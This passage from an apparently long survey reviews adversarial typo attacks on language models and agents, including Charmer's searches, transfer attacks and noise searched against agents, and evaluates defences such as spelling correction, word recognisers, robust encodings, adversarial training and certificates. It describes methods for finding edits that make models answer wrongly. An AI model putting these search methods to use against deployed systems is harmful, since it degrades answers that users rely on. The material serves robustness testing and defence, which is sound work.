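| Film reviews (SST-2) | 95.5% | 2.55 | 50.8% | 5.24 |
| QNLI | 93.5% | 2.40 | 49.9% | 3.86 |
| RTE | 97.1% | 1.68 | 51.0% | 2.67 |

(The paper's text claims more than 95% on every benchmark, but its own QNLI result is lower.)

These rates are far higher than the 56% of right answers that Mistral-7B lost on GSM8K, but the attacks and tasks differ too much to conclude that Llama 2 was the weaker model. Unlike Gan and colleagues' attack, Charmer searches directly for wrong answers, isn't limited to plausible typos and stops as soon as it succeeds. All three tasks also have just two possible answers, so once an edit has made both about equally likely, a search that tries hundreds of texts will soon find one that the model gets wrong.

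### GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 with random typos

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of random typos on GPT-4o and on GPT-5.4, a 2026 model. They used 100 questions from each of their four test sets, with either a neighbouring-key error or a swap in 10% of the words. They ran GPT-5.4 twice, once with its built-in reasoning switched off and once with it set to high.

| Model | Average: clean | Average: keyboard | Average: swaps | GSM8K: clean | GSM8K: keyboard | GSM8K: swaps |
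|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% | 85% | 81% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 97% | 93% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning high | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% | 96% | 87% | 73% |

Typos clearly still matter for these models. Zhu and colleagues go further and conclude that reasoning makes GPT-5.4 more fragile, perhaps because an early misreading spreads through a longer chain of steps. The scores lean that way, but the samples are small. With keyboard typos, the two settings differ by nearly six points over 400 questions, and a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 11 points. With swaps, the interval is −1 to 9. (Both treat the two sets of answers as independent; comparing them question by question would be more precise.)

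In the same paper, when asked to answer GSM8K questions without written steps, GPT-4o scored 42% on clean questions and 50% on questions with keyboard typos. Typos are unlikely to make arithmetic easier, so an eight-point change can probably arise by chance in a sample of this size.

GPT-5.4 lost an average of 14.7 points to keyboard typos in its reasoning setting. The paper calls this the largest loss of any configuration, but Llama-3.1-8B lost almost as much, at 14.6 points. With swaps, all four small open models lost more than GPT-5.4 did in either setting.

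Some of the loss from swaps on GSM8K may come from altered numbers, as with the open models. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 lost 15 points on GSM8K but only one on BoolQ.

### Comparing random typos between studies

Enough random typos can ruin a model's accuracy. In the same paper, Qwen3.5-9B's GSM8K score fell from 84.5% to 76.0% with keyboard typos in 5% of the words, 70.6% with typos in 10%, 46.1% in 20% and 19.1% in 30%.

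A tester can't use another study's random typos as a control, because their effect varies between studies. Gan and colleagues found that four random typos lowered Mistral-7B's GSM8K score by 4.5 points, while four typos chosen by search lowered it by 16.6. Zhu and colleagues put keyboard typos in 10% of the words, or roughly four or five per question, and a later version of the same model lost 12.1 points, which is closer to Gan and colleagues' result for searched typos than to their result for random ones.

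The mix of errors may explain much of this. Gan and colleagues' dictionary includes doubled letters and extra spaces, which often leave a word easy to recognise, and it may never change a digit. The model versions and prompts also differ. Comparing one paper's result for searched typos with the other's result for random typos would make the search look almost useless.

### Voice commands and legal questions

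Anyone choosing a model for a particular task needs to know how much typos affect its performance on that task. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 open models of up to 9 billion parameters on intent classification, in which the model reads a request such as "Set an alarm for 7am" and picks its purpose from a list. Many of the models, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, are much older than the study.

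In one test, random characters were inserted, deleted and replaced in 500 requests to a voice assistant. Among the 28 models that scored above 30% on clean text, scores fell by 1.3 to 25.9 points. Swapping neighbouring words did much less harm, lowering scores by 2.2 points on average, and removing punctuation made almost no difference.

Ganesh and colleagues recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for text with many typos because it lost only 1.3 points, while Qwen2-7B-Instruct lost 11.7. But without typos, Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest score of any model, 71.8%, compared with 62.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With typos, Qwen2 scored about 60.1% and Qwen2.5 about 61.1%, a difference of five requests out of 500, and they sampled the typos only once. On these results, either model would serve a user who makes many typos about equally well, and Qwen2 would serve a careful typist better.

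DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning, had the largest loss, 25.9 points. Every model was limited to 20 output tokens, and a smaller version of this one scored zero on requests without typos because its reasoning used all 20. If typos make the 7B model reason for longer, part of its loss may come from the token limit.

Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that legal benchmarks measure performance on questions that experts have tidied up, whereas people without lawyers write messier ones. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams and added random deletions, swaps and neighbouring-key errors to every fourth, third or second word. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini generally did worse, and their ranking changed. With 100 questions, each score has a 95% interval of up to ten points either way, so the change in ranking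 could easily be due to chance. Lou and Shin present the experiment as a starting point and draw no firm conclusions.

The paper's sample question begins "Based o the followung context, lease select ll statements taht do nt apply". The paper describes it as having one typo in every four words, but six of these thirteen words are wrong. One of the six is "not", which determines which statements to select. GPT-4.1-nano detected some of the typos and began several answers with "Likely a typo", although it was prompted to give only a choice.

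### Tool-using agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task over several steps by calling other programs and reading what they return. Typos could matter more to an agent than to a chatbot, since a program that looks up a customer or a file may need the name spelled exactly.

Of these studies, *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to that problem. It tested 24 models as agents under two kinds of noise, neither of which involved typos. In one, users gave vague or contradictory instructions or changed the subject. In the other, tools failed or returned incomplete or false results.

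The study did use a search, however. A language model generated the noise, and the experimenters kept revising its instructions to make the noise harm a reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while leaving the task solvable. They then used the final instructions unchanged for every model, which makes this a transfer attack.

On τ²-Bench, which tests agents in conversations with users, GPT-5.2 completed 81% of tasks without noise, 72% with noisy users and 61% with noisy tools. The figures for o3 were 70%, 68% and 57%. With both kinds of noise, o3 lost less than GPT-5.2 even though the search may have targeted o3, so transferred noise doesn't always do less damage to the new target than to the old one.

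Wang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning doesn't protect agents from noise and often comes with lower robustness, but their τ²-Bench scores are more mixed. Noisy tools cut Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score from 71% to 48% with reasoning off, and from 73% to 57% with it on. Tool noise differs from Zhu and colleagues' typos, but these scores are still a reason not to generalise from the GPT-5.4 result.

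### Which studies ran a search

| Study | Models | What changed | How the experimenters chose the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues | nine, up to GPT-4 | keyboard slips, extra spaces | search, direct or transferred |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 7B | any character | direct search |
| Zhu and colleagues | small open models, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 | neighbouring keys, swaps | at random |
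| Ganesh and colleagues | 41 open models | inserted, deleted or replaced characters | at random |
| Lou and Shin | three small OpenAI models | deletions, swaps, neighbouring keys | at random |
| Wang and colleagues | 24 agents, including GPT-5.2 | instructions and tool results, not spelling | search, then transferred |

None of these studies ran a search for harmful typos on a 2026 frontier model, and none measured the effect of typos on agents. GPT-5.4's losses with random typos therefore don't show how it would perform under an attack. Mistral-7B's average loss was more than four times as large with typos found by search as with random ones, but applying that ratio to GPT-5.4 would be a guess.

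### Does a high score predict robustness?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that robustness largely improves along with accuracy. If so, testers could skip much of this work. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six test sets, in 24 versions with different wordings, worked examples, sampling settings or added noise such as random strings. They counted a model as robust on a question only if its answer was the same in all 24. Across the pairs of model and test set, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

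High accuracy alone doesn't explain the relationship. On film reviews, the models were 95–97% accurate and gave consistent answers on 81–94% of questions. If errors had been independent across versions of a question, a model with 96% accuracy would have got all 24 versions right only 0.96²⁴ = 38% of the time.

Ganesh and colleagues, by contrast, found that clean accuracy didn't predict which models would be robust to typos. The two findings are compatible because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' pattern comes largely from differences between easy and hard test sets, while Ganesh and colleagues compared models on a single test set. Models with similar scores on the same task can still differ widely in robustness. On BoolQ, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger gave consistent answers on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

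Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested no closed models and caution that their conclusions may not extend to strong adversarial attacks. Even on the film reviews, 6–19% of questions got a different answer in at least one of 24 harmless versions, and a typo search can try thousands of versions.

### Why a fixed set of attacked questions ages

A fixed set such as R²ATA becomes less informative over time. Its typos harmed Mistral-7B's performance, but a newer model with a different tokeniser and training data will have different weak points, and the set will still test for the old ones.

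The questions also become too easy as models improve. GPT-5.4 scores 97% on clean GSM8K, so most of the problems are well within its ability, and it may still solve them when a typo makes a word unreadable. A small drop in accuracy on these questions doesn't rule out a larger one on harder questions.

Publishing the edited questions is another problem, because a model may have been trained on them. Developers can also tune a model until it does well on one particular list of typos.

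Faulty questions matter more as models improve. If the typos change the correct answer in 3% of the questions, those questions could account for only a small part of Mistral-7B's 24.5-point loss but nearly half of GPT-4's seven-point loss.

It's therefore better to keep the program that makes the typos than the typos themselves, and to rerun the search on new questions for each new model. The old typos are still useful for comparison with earlier results.

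### Why weak transfer doesn't show robustness

GPT-4's small losses don't show that it is robust, because a model as fragile as Mistral-7B could produce the same result if its weak points were different.

Suppose a question has 700 possible single typos, of which seven make model A answer wrongly and seven unrelated ones make model B answer wrongly. A full search on either model would find a typo that works against it. But a typo chosen because it works against A has only a 1% chance of working against B, so a transfer test would leave B's score almost unchanged. GPT-4's 81% with eight edits is therefore an upper limit on its robust accuracy, and a search on GPT-4 itself might have lowered it much further.

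A tester can strengthen a transfer attack by searching on several models and keeping typos that harm all of them, or by trying many typos per question on the target. If the provider allows enough queries, a direct black-box search is better. With 100 questions and 60 candidate typos for each, one round takes 6,000 answers. This is feasible for a research group, since Ashury-Tahan and colleagues collected about 130,000 answers for their study.

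### How to report a result

A useful report gives the clean score, the score with random typos of the same number and kinds, and the score with searched typos, all on the same questions. Here is an invented example with 400 questions and four edits in each:

| Condition | Accuracy | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Fall from clean (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.0% | – | – | – |
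| Random typos | 87.5% | 18 | 8 | 2.5 points (0.0 to 5.0) |
| Searched typos | 70.0% | 84 | 4 | 20.0 points (15.8 to 24.2) |

The attack succeeded on 84 of the 360 questions that the model first answered correctly, an attack success rate of 23%. The intervals account only for variation from the choice of questions. To measure variation from the search and from the model's sampling, the tester should repeat both on at least some of the questions and report the spread separately. The tester should also list, in the random row, how many random versions of each question were given to the model.

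Other people can interpret the result only if they know how the tester produced it. The tester should report the exact model version, the test date, the permitted errors, the number of candidates per question, and the model used for the search. The tester should also count refusals separately from wrong answers and state how many edited questions the human readers rejected.

A report of the results should also print examples with the model's full answers. The most striking failures give a misleading picture of the rest, even though they make the best illustrations. Ten failures drawn at random, with the clean and edited questions side by side, let readers judge whether the typos look accidental and whether the expected answers are still correct.

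## Defending against adversarial typos and testing the defence

A developer can clean up the text before it reaches the model, train the model on typos, or switch to a model that takes individual characters as input. Cleaning takes the least work because it doesn't change the model, but it adds a component that introduces its own errors and that an attacker can target.

### Normalising spaces

Extra spaces are the most common edit in R²ATA, and one line of code can replace any run of spaces with a single space before the text reaches the tokeniser. This completely repairs extra spaces between words, but not a space inside a word, such as "f oolish". A program can join two fragments if neither is a word but together they form one. It should leave "may be" alone, because the writer may not have meant "maybe". It should also skip program code and tables, where spaces can carry meaning.

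Testing this rule on the saved R²ATA questions would overstate its effectiveness, because the search that produced them chose edits to spaces when those edits still worked. An attacker who knows about the rule will edit letters instead, so the tester has to rerun the search with the rule in place.

Missing spaces are harder to repair but may matter less. Removing up to a quarter of the spaces barely changed the accuracy of any of the four models that Lee and Lee tested in Korean, perhaps because the tokenisers recover many of the word boundaries.

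### Spelling correction

Pruthi and colleagues ran the input to several film-review classifiers through After the Deadline, an open-source, context-aware spelling corrector, and searched again for the most harmful single typo. BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 45.8% to 67.0%, but the accuracy of a classifier that reads whole words fell from 58.6% to 55.8%. Without the corrector, the whole-word classifier receives most misspellings as the same "unknown" token, but with it an attacker can look for a typo that gets corrected to the wrong word, which probably does more harm than an unknown one.

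A corrector can also damage correct text. It might change the goalkeeper's name from "Cech" to "Czech", or correct the spelling of a variable called "recieve_count" in only one line of a program and so break the program. It also can't repair numbers, since nothing in the spelling of "$19" shows that the writer meant "$18". A sensible rule is to leave code, names and anything with a digit unchanged, though typos in those places will then get through.

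Lee and Lee present three selected outputs from KoGEC, a Korean corrector. It repaired one exam question and left another unchanged, apparently because the typos had produced valid syllables. The third question asked for the incorrect description of accounting information, and KoGEC dropped the word "accounting". Losing a word is worse than leaving a typo uncorrected, because the new sentence reads well and the model has no sign that anything is missing. The three examples don't show how often each kind of failure happens.

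### Detecting typos and leaving them in place

A system can also detect that a question contains typos and use more computation to answer it, without changing the text. Lee and Lee trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal vector for the last token of each question. When the probe detects a probable typo, the model reasons step by step; otherwise it answers directly. They report that this keeps a substantial part of the accuracy gained from step-by-step reasoning with a fraction of the computation.

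To check that it hadn't just memorised particular errors, the probe was trained on three kinds of typo and tested on a fourth, using different questions. When given one misspelt and one clean question, it scored the misspelt one higher 90–94% of the time, depending on the model.

Those results cover typo rates from 5% to 25% of syllables, so detecting a single typo may be much harder. The typos were also random, whereas an attacker with access to the probe could search for typos that harm the answer and keep the probe's score low.

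### A word recogniser

Pruthi and colleagues' defence is a small network that reads the whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" are therefore the same input, and the network has to use context to tell "trail" from "trial". They misspelt the words in film reviews and trained the network to restore them, so that it would learn to handle missing, added and wrong letters.

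The recogniser knows 10,000 words. When it doesn't recognise one, it can pass the word on unchanged, ask a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, or substitute a neutral word such as "a". These are the results with BERT:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | One searched typo | Two searched typos | Words restored wrongly | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | – | – |
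| After the Deadline | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% | 11.2% | – |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 30.3% |
| Recogniser with a second recogniser | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 10.6% | 11.3% |

The version that substitutes "a" makes more mistakes than the one with a second recogniser, yet it protects BERT slightly better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity. They take one word, generate every permitted misspelling of it, and count how many different inputs reach the classifier:

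$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{number of different inputs to the classifier}}{\text{number of misspellings}}$$

If a word has 100 misspellings and the defence passes unknown words through unchanged, an attacker can produce about 30 different inputs. Replacing unknown words with "a" reduces that to about 11, so the attacker has fewer chances to find a harmful one.

The substitution can reduce accuracy on clean text when names matter. In a paraphrase test with 200 sentence pairs, BERT's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 84.0% because the recogniser altered some correctly spelt names.

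### Robust encodings

Jones and colleagues took the idea of low sensitivity further. Their robust encodings replace each word with a code shared by similar words and their likely misspellings. The classifier trains on the codes and never receives the original spelling. If every permitted misspelling of a sentence gives the same codes, no permitted typo can change the classifier's answer.

The difficulty is deciding which words should share a code. If "at" and "aunt" have different codes, the typo "aut" can turn one into the other. Giving them the same code removes the problem, but then the classifier can't tell them apart. Jones and colleagues call the two goals stability and fidelity. For a set of clusters *C*, in which the words of a cluster share a code, they define

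$$\text{Stab}(C) = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,|B(w_i)| \qquad\qquad \text{Fid}(C) = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,\lVert v_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

Here ρ(*w*) is how often the word *w* occurs, and |*B*(*w*)| is the number of different codes that its permitted spellings can receive. Each word has a vector *v*, and μ is the frequency-weighted average of the vectors in its cluster. Stability is highest when all of a word's permitted spellings receive the same code, and fidelity is highest when no two words share a code.

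Because of the weighting, it costs little to merge a rare word with a common one. If one word accounts for 99% of a cluster's uses and another for 1%, the loss of fidelity is 0.02 times the cluster's frequency. If they are equally common, it is 0.5 times. A program starts with 100,000 separate words and keeps merging the pair of clusters that most improves

$$\Phi(C) = \gamma\,\text{Fid}(C) + (1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}(C)$$

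Clustering stops when no merger helps. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3. They also tested a version that optimizes only for stability. It puts two words in the same cluster if they share a typo or are linked by a chain of shared typos.

These are the average results on six classification tasks, where the attacker may put one typo in every word:

| System | Clean accuracy | Under a beam search | Under every permitted typo |
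|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | unknown |
| BERT trained with random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | unknown |
| BERT with Pruthi's recogniser | 78.2% | 35.3% | unknown |
| BERT with codes chosen for stability only | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| BERT with codes balanced by Φ | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The last column is exact. A film review has far too many permitted misspellings to test one by one, but they usually produce fewer than nine different sets of codes, and in 66% of the reviews they all produce the same one. The program can therefore test every set. (It counts the rare text with more than 10,000 sets as a failure.)

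Clean accuracy falls by about ten points on average, and by more on tasks that depend on exact wording. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 84.6% to 69.1%. Accuracy on arithmetic would probably fall further, because the stability-only version would have to give a single code to "to", "too" and "two", which are each one typo apart, and another to "for" and "four".

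### How Charmer broke both defences

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained both defences for film reviews and attacked them with Charmer, the search that edits the most harmful positions first. They ran it under the Pruthi–Jones constraints, then lifted one constraint at a time, and finally lifted them all. The table gives the attack success rates:

| What the attack may do | Word recogniser | Robust encodings |
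|---|---|---|
| Obey all five constraints | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Also edit short words | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Also edit a word twice | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Also edit last letters | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Also edit first letters | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Also use or edit other characters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| Ignore all constraints | 100% | 100% |

The recogniser did badly even under the constraints it was designed for. Pruthi and colleagues had tested it with one or two typos. Charmer could make up to ten edits, but its successful attacks used only about two on average.

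Robust encodings performed as guaranteed. Jones and colleagues' calculation implies that permitted typos can make their system misclassify about 3% of the film reviews it otherwise classifies correctly, so a rate of 0.96% is unsurprising. The guarantee doesn't cover other edits. Inserting a comma or digit probably produces a string that isn't in the code table as a word or a known misspelling, and the system then replaces the whole word with a blank. That would let an attacker delete any word in the review.

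Some of the edits that produced the 98.09% figure are not plausible typing errors, so someone concerned only with honest users could discount it. The 71.72% figure is harder to discount, because people do mistype the last letters of words.

With all constraints lifted, Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits to fool BERT behind the word recogniser, compared with 1.47 for BERT alone. A success rate measured with an attack that respects the defence's assumptions is therefore a poor guide to how the defence will perform against an attacker who ignores them. To test the defence, someone who knows how it works has to look for edits that its designers didn't account for.

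### Training on searched typos

Adversarial training changes the model itself. At each step, a search looks for a harmful version of every training text, and the model learns to handle that version:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{S' \in \mathcal{S}_k(S)} \mathcal{L}_{\theta}(S')\right]$$

The inner maximum is the typo search, and the outer minimum adjusts the model's weights θ. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a variant of this objective, called TRADES, that also rewards accuracy on clean text. They trained BERT on film reviews from five random starting points, using either Charmer with one edit or TextGrad, which replaces whole tokens:

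| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of one-edit attacks | Success of word substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| With Charmer | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| With TextGrad | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Training with Charmer roughly doubled accuracy under a one-edit attack, from 33% of all reviews to 69%. It gave no protection against word substitution, and training on substitutions gave none against typos. The typo test used the same search and one-edit limit as the training examples, so the results don't show how accurate the model would be against three edits or a different search.

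Pruthi and colleagues had much less success. Their adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under a one-typo attack from 45.8% to 47.0%, and fine-tuning on randomly chosen typos lowered it to 41.0%. They found that the models learned the training examples but didn't generalise to misspellings of new words. The two studies differ in their training objective, permitted edits and search, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

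The computation needed for the search limits where developers can use this method. Charmer runs the model a thousand or more times for each edit, which may be practical for fine-tuning a small classifier but not for training a large language model from scratch. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a method that needs less computation because it shifts the input in the direction that most increases the loss, without generating misspelt text. But the shifted input may not correspond to anything a person could type.

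### Training on random noise

Random typos can be added to training text without searching for the ones that most harm a model. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) report in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that training on corrupted text improved accuracy under noise by up to 19% while preserving performance on clean text. Their character noise replaces letters with random ones, and they explicitly distinguish it from errors crafted against a particular model. Training on random typos may do little against an attack that searches for harmful ones. In Jones and colleagues' test, BERT trained this way had 12.2% accuracy under a beam search.

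Tao and colleagues also give a reason to test each model separately. They compared nine models that turn sentences into vectors. When they deleted words at random, the models' scores fell along nearly the same curve, with a typical spread of 2.2% of the average. When they replaced characters, the spread was 14.2%. They attribute much of the difference to tokenisation. At the same rate of corruption, character noise changed the token sequence four to ten times as much as deleting words did, depending on the tokeniser. A developer who switches to a model with a different tokeniser can't assume the old test results still apply.

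### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate proves that no harmful typo exists within a stated number of edits, which a failed search cannot prove. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduces LipsLev, a method that produces such proofs for small text classifiers.

The method calculates a number *G*, the most that a single edit can change the gap between two classes' scores. If the classifier prefers class *y* to every other class ŷ, the number of edits it can certainly withstand is

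$$k^{\star}(S) = \min_{\hat{y} \neq y} \left\lfloor \frac{f(S)_y - f(S)_{\hat{y}}}{G_{y,\hat{y}}} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the gap is 2.6 and one edit can change it by at most 1, the answer stays the same under any two edits. The edits can be insertions, deletions or replacements anywhere in the text, including the first letters and punctuation that defeated the earlier defences.

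To keep *G* small, the experimenters divided the output of each layer by the most that the layer can magnify a change. They then calculated verified accuracy, the share of texts that the classifier gets right and can certify. The table uses the setting that verified most texts at two edits:

| Texts | Clean | Charmer, one edit | Verified, one edit | Charmer, two edits | Verified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
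| News topics (AG-News) | 74.80% | 62.20% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 69.69% | 45.26% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 69.57% | 61.17% | 28.73% | 52.20% | 6.80% |
| Fake news (50 texts) | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the Charmer and verified figures. The experimenters also tried every possible single edit, which gave an exact accuracy of 62.07% on news topics. Charmer's one-edit figure was therefore almost exact, and the verified figure was lower, at 38.80%, because LipsLev could not certify some texts that no single edit could break. The exhaustive check took 29 seconds per text, while LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second.

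The restricted classifiers are much less accurate on clean text. In a separate comparison on film-review sentences, they scored 63–67%, while classifiers with ordinary training scored 86–89%. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score 55.7%. One classifier in the comparison nearly did this, and its verified accuracy was 55.7%, far higher than that of the useful classifiers. Typos cannot change the output of a model that ignores its input, so a robustness score means little without the clean accuracy.

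These classifiers have a single convolutional layer and process one character at a time. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that LipsLev doesn't extend to current language models, because it can't handle tokenisers and a standard transformer can magnify a small change without limit. A later review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), still describes LipsLev as a method for convolutional classifiers.

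For larger models, certificates come from randomised smoothing, in which the system runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a vote. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) alters the copies by deleting tokens at random. Suppose an attacker replaces one token and the system deletes each token with 90% probability. In nine copies out of ten, the replaced token disappears and the attack has no effect, so the true share of votes for an answer can change by at most ten percentage points. AdaptDel adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the text, because longer texts can lose a larger share of their tokens and remain classifiable.

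These certificates hold only with high probability, and for text they count edits to tokens. Mistyping "lower" as "lpwer" amounts to three token edits, so a certificate for two wouldn't cover it. *CluCERT* (2025) also uses smoothing to certify language models, but only against replacing words with synonyms.

For some tasks, a guarantee that no edit changes the model's answer is undesirable. A model that gave the same answer to Archie's beef-jerky problem after any single edit would give the same price per stick for an $18 bag and a $19 one. The certificate would have to exclude edits to numbers and any other edits that change the correct answer.

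### Models that read bytes

Computers store text in bytes, and an unaccented English letter takes one byte. A model that reads bytes has no tokens for a typo to break up. Altıntaş and colleagues give a milder version of this argument in *TokSuite*, where they observed that tokenisers that store whole words tended to be more vulnerable to noise than those that use smaller pieces.

*ByT5* (2021) compared a byte-level model with mT5, a similar model that reads tokens. When training included the noise, mT5's performance fell further than ByT5's under every kind of noise. ByT5 was also more robust to noise that neither model had seen in training. More recent designs group the bytes into longer units inside the network, which reduces the computation needed for long texts. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) reports that its model scored eight points higher on average than a token model trained on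 the same data, on a noisy version of HellaSwag. In this test, the model picks the best continuation of a text from four options.

*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) introduces H-Net, which learns where to divide the bytes, and breaks down the HellaSwag results by type of noise. All the models had trained on clean text. These are some of the scores, with the models matched for data and computation:

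| Model | Reads | Spaced-out capitals | Missing letters | Random capitals | Repeated letters | All capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, smaller | tokens | 31.1% | 29.9% | 27.1% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| SpaceByte++ | bytes | 31.0% | 30.9% | 35.8% | 29.3% | 54.0% |
| Transformer, larger | tokens | 31.6% | 30.7% | 28.0% | 28.5% | 43.0% |
| H-Net, one stage | bytes | 30.9% | 32.7% | 39.2% | 31.2% | 58.4% |

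Most of the byte models' advantage comes from capital letters. With missing letters, which are much closer to typing errors, their lead is one or two points, and every score is close to the 25% expected from guessing. A test with fewer missing letters would show more clearly whether reading bytes helps with typos.

Later papers have similar limitations. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) converts existing token models to read bytes, and all six models in its comparison scored 15 to 21 points lower with noise than without it. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) found that two byte-level models were much more robust to noise than a token-level Llama 3.2. In *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), the proposed model averaged 29.00% over clean and noisy text and a standard transformer averaged 27.73%, so both are again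 close to guessing.

*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) tested a model that combines bytes into words before the main processing. With 10% of the characters in each word shuffled, replaced or deleted, it lost less accuracy than a token model. The largest difference was again with capitals, where the token model lost three times as much accuracy.

These tests apply random or blanket changes, and a search for the most damaging typos could give a different result. Pruthi and colleagues' character-level classifier lost 54% of its correct answers when a search chose a single typo, compared with 49% for BERT and 26% for the word-level classifier. The character-level classifier was small and is now old, but its result is a reason to run the same kind of search on a byte-level model before relying on that model as a defence.

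### A test for a defended system

1. Before testing, write down which edits the defence should handle and what it must leave unchanged. Then freeze the whole system, including the corrector's word list.
2. Run correctly spelt text through any cleaning step and compare the output with the input. Include unusual names, foreign words, code, product numbers and quantities, and count every unwanted change. Measure clean accuracy with and without the defence.
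3. Search for harmful typos again on the complete system. Each candidate should pass through the cleaning step before the search computes its loss. If that step has no gradient, use a search that needs only outputs, with at least as many evaluations per question as on the undefended model.
4. Lift the permitted set's restrictions one at a time. Try spaces, punctuation, first letters, last letters, short words and repeated edits to one word, and report each result separately.
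5. If the model trained on typos, use a different search and a larger edit budget than in training. If the defence involves random choices, rerun every successful typo several times.
6. On a small sample, try every permitted single edit, to see how many failures the search missed.
7. Test random typos as well, on both the original and the defended system, because they are closer to what most users will type.

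Whether a defence is worth having depends on how often attacks happen. If it costs *c* points of accuracy on clean text and gains *g* points on attacked text, it raises overall accuracy only when the share of inputs under attack is greater than

$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

For Pruthi and colleagues' best recogniser, *c* is 2.0 and *g* is 29.2 against one typo found by search, so the break-even point is about 6% of inputs. It is about 13% for adversarial training with Charmer and 14% for robust encodings, though each figure depends on the attack used in that study. A spam filter may well receive that many attacks, but a homework helper almost certainly won't. For ordinary typos *g* is usually much smaller, so the developer should repeat the calculation with the random-typo results from step 7.
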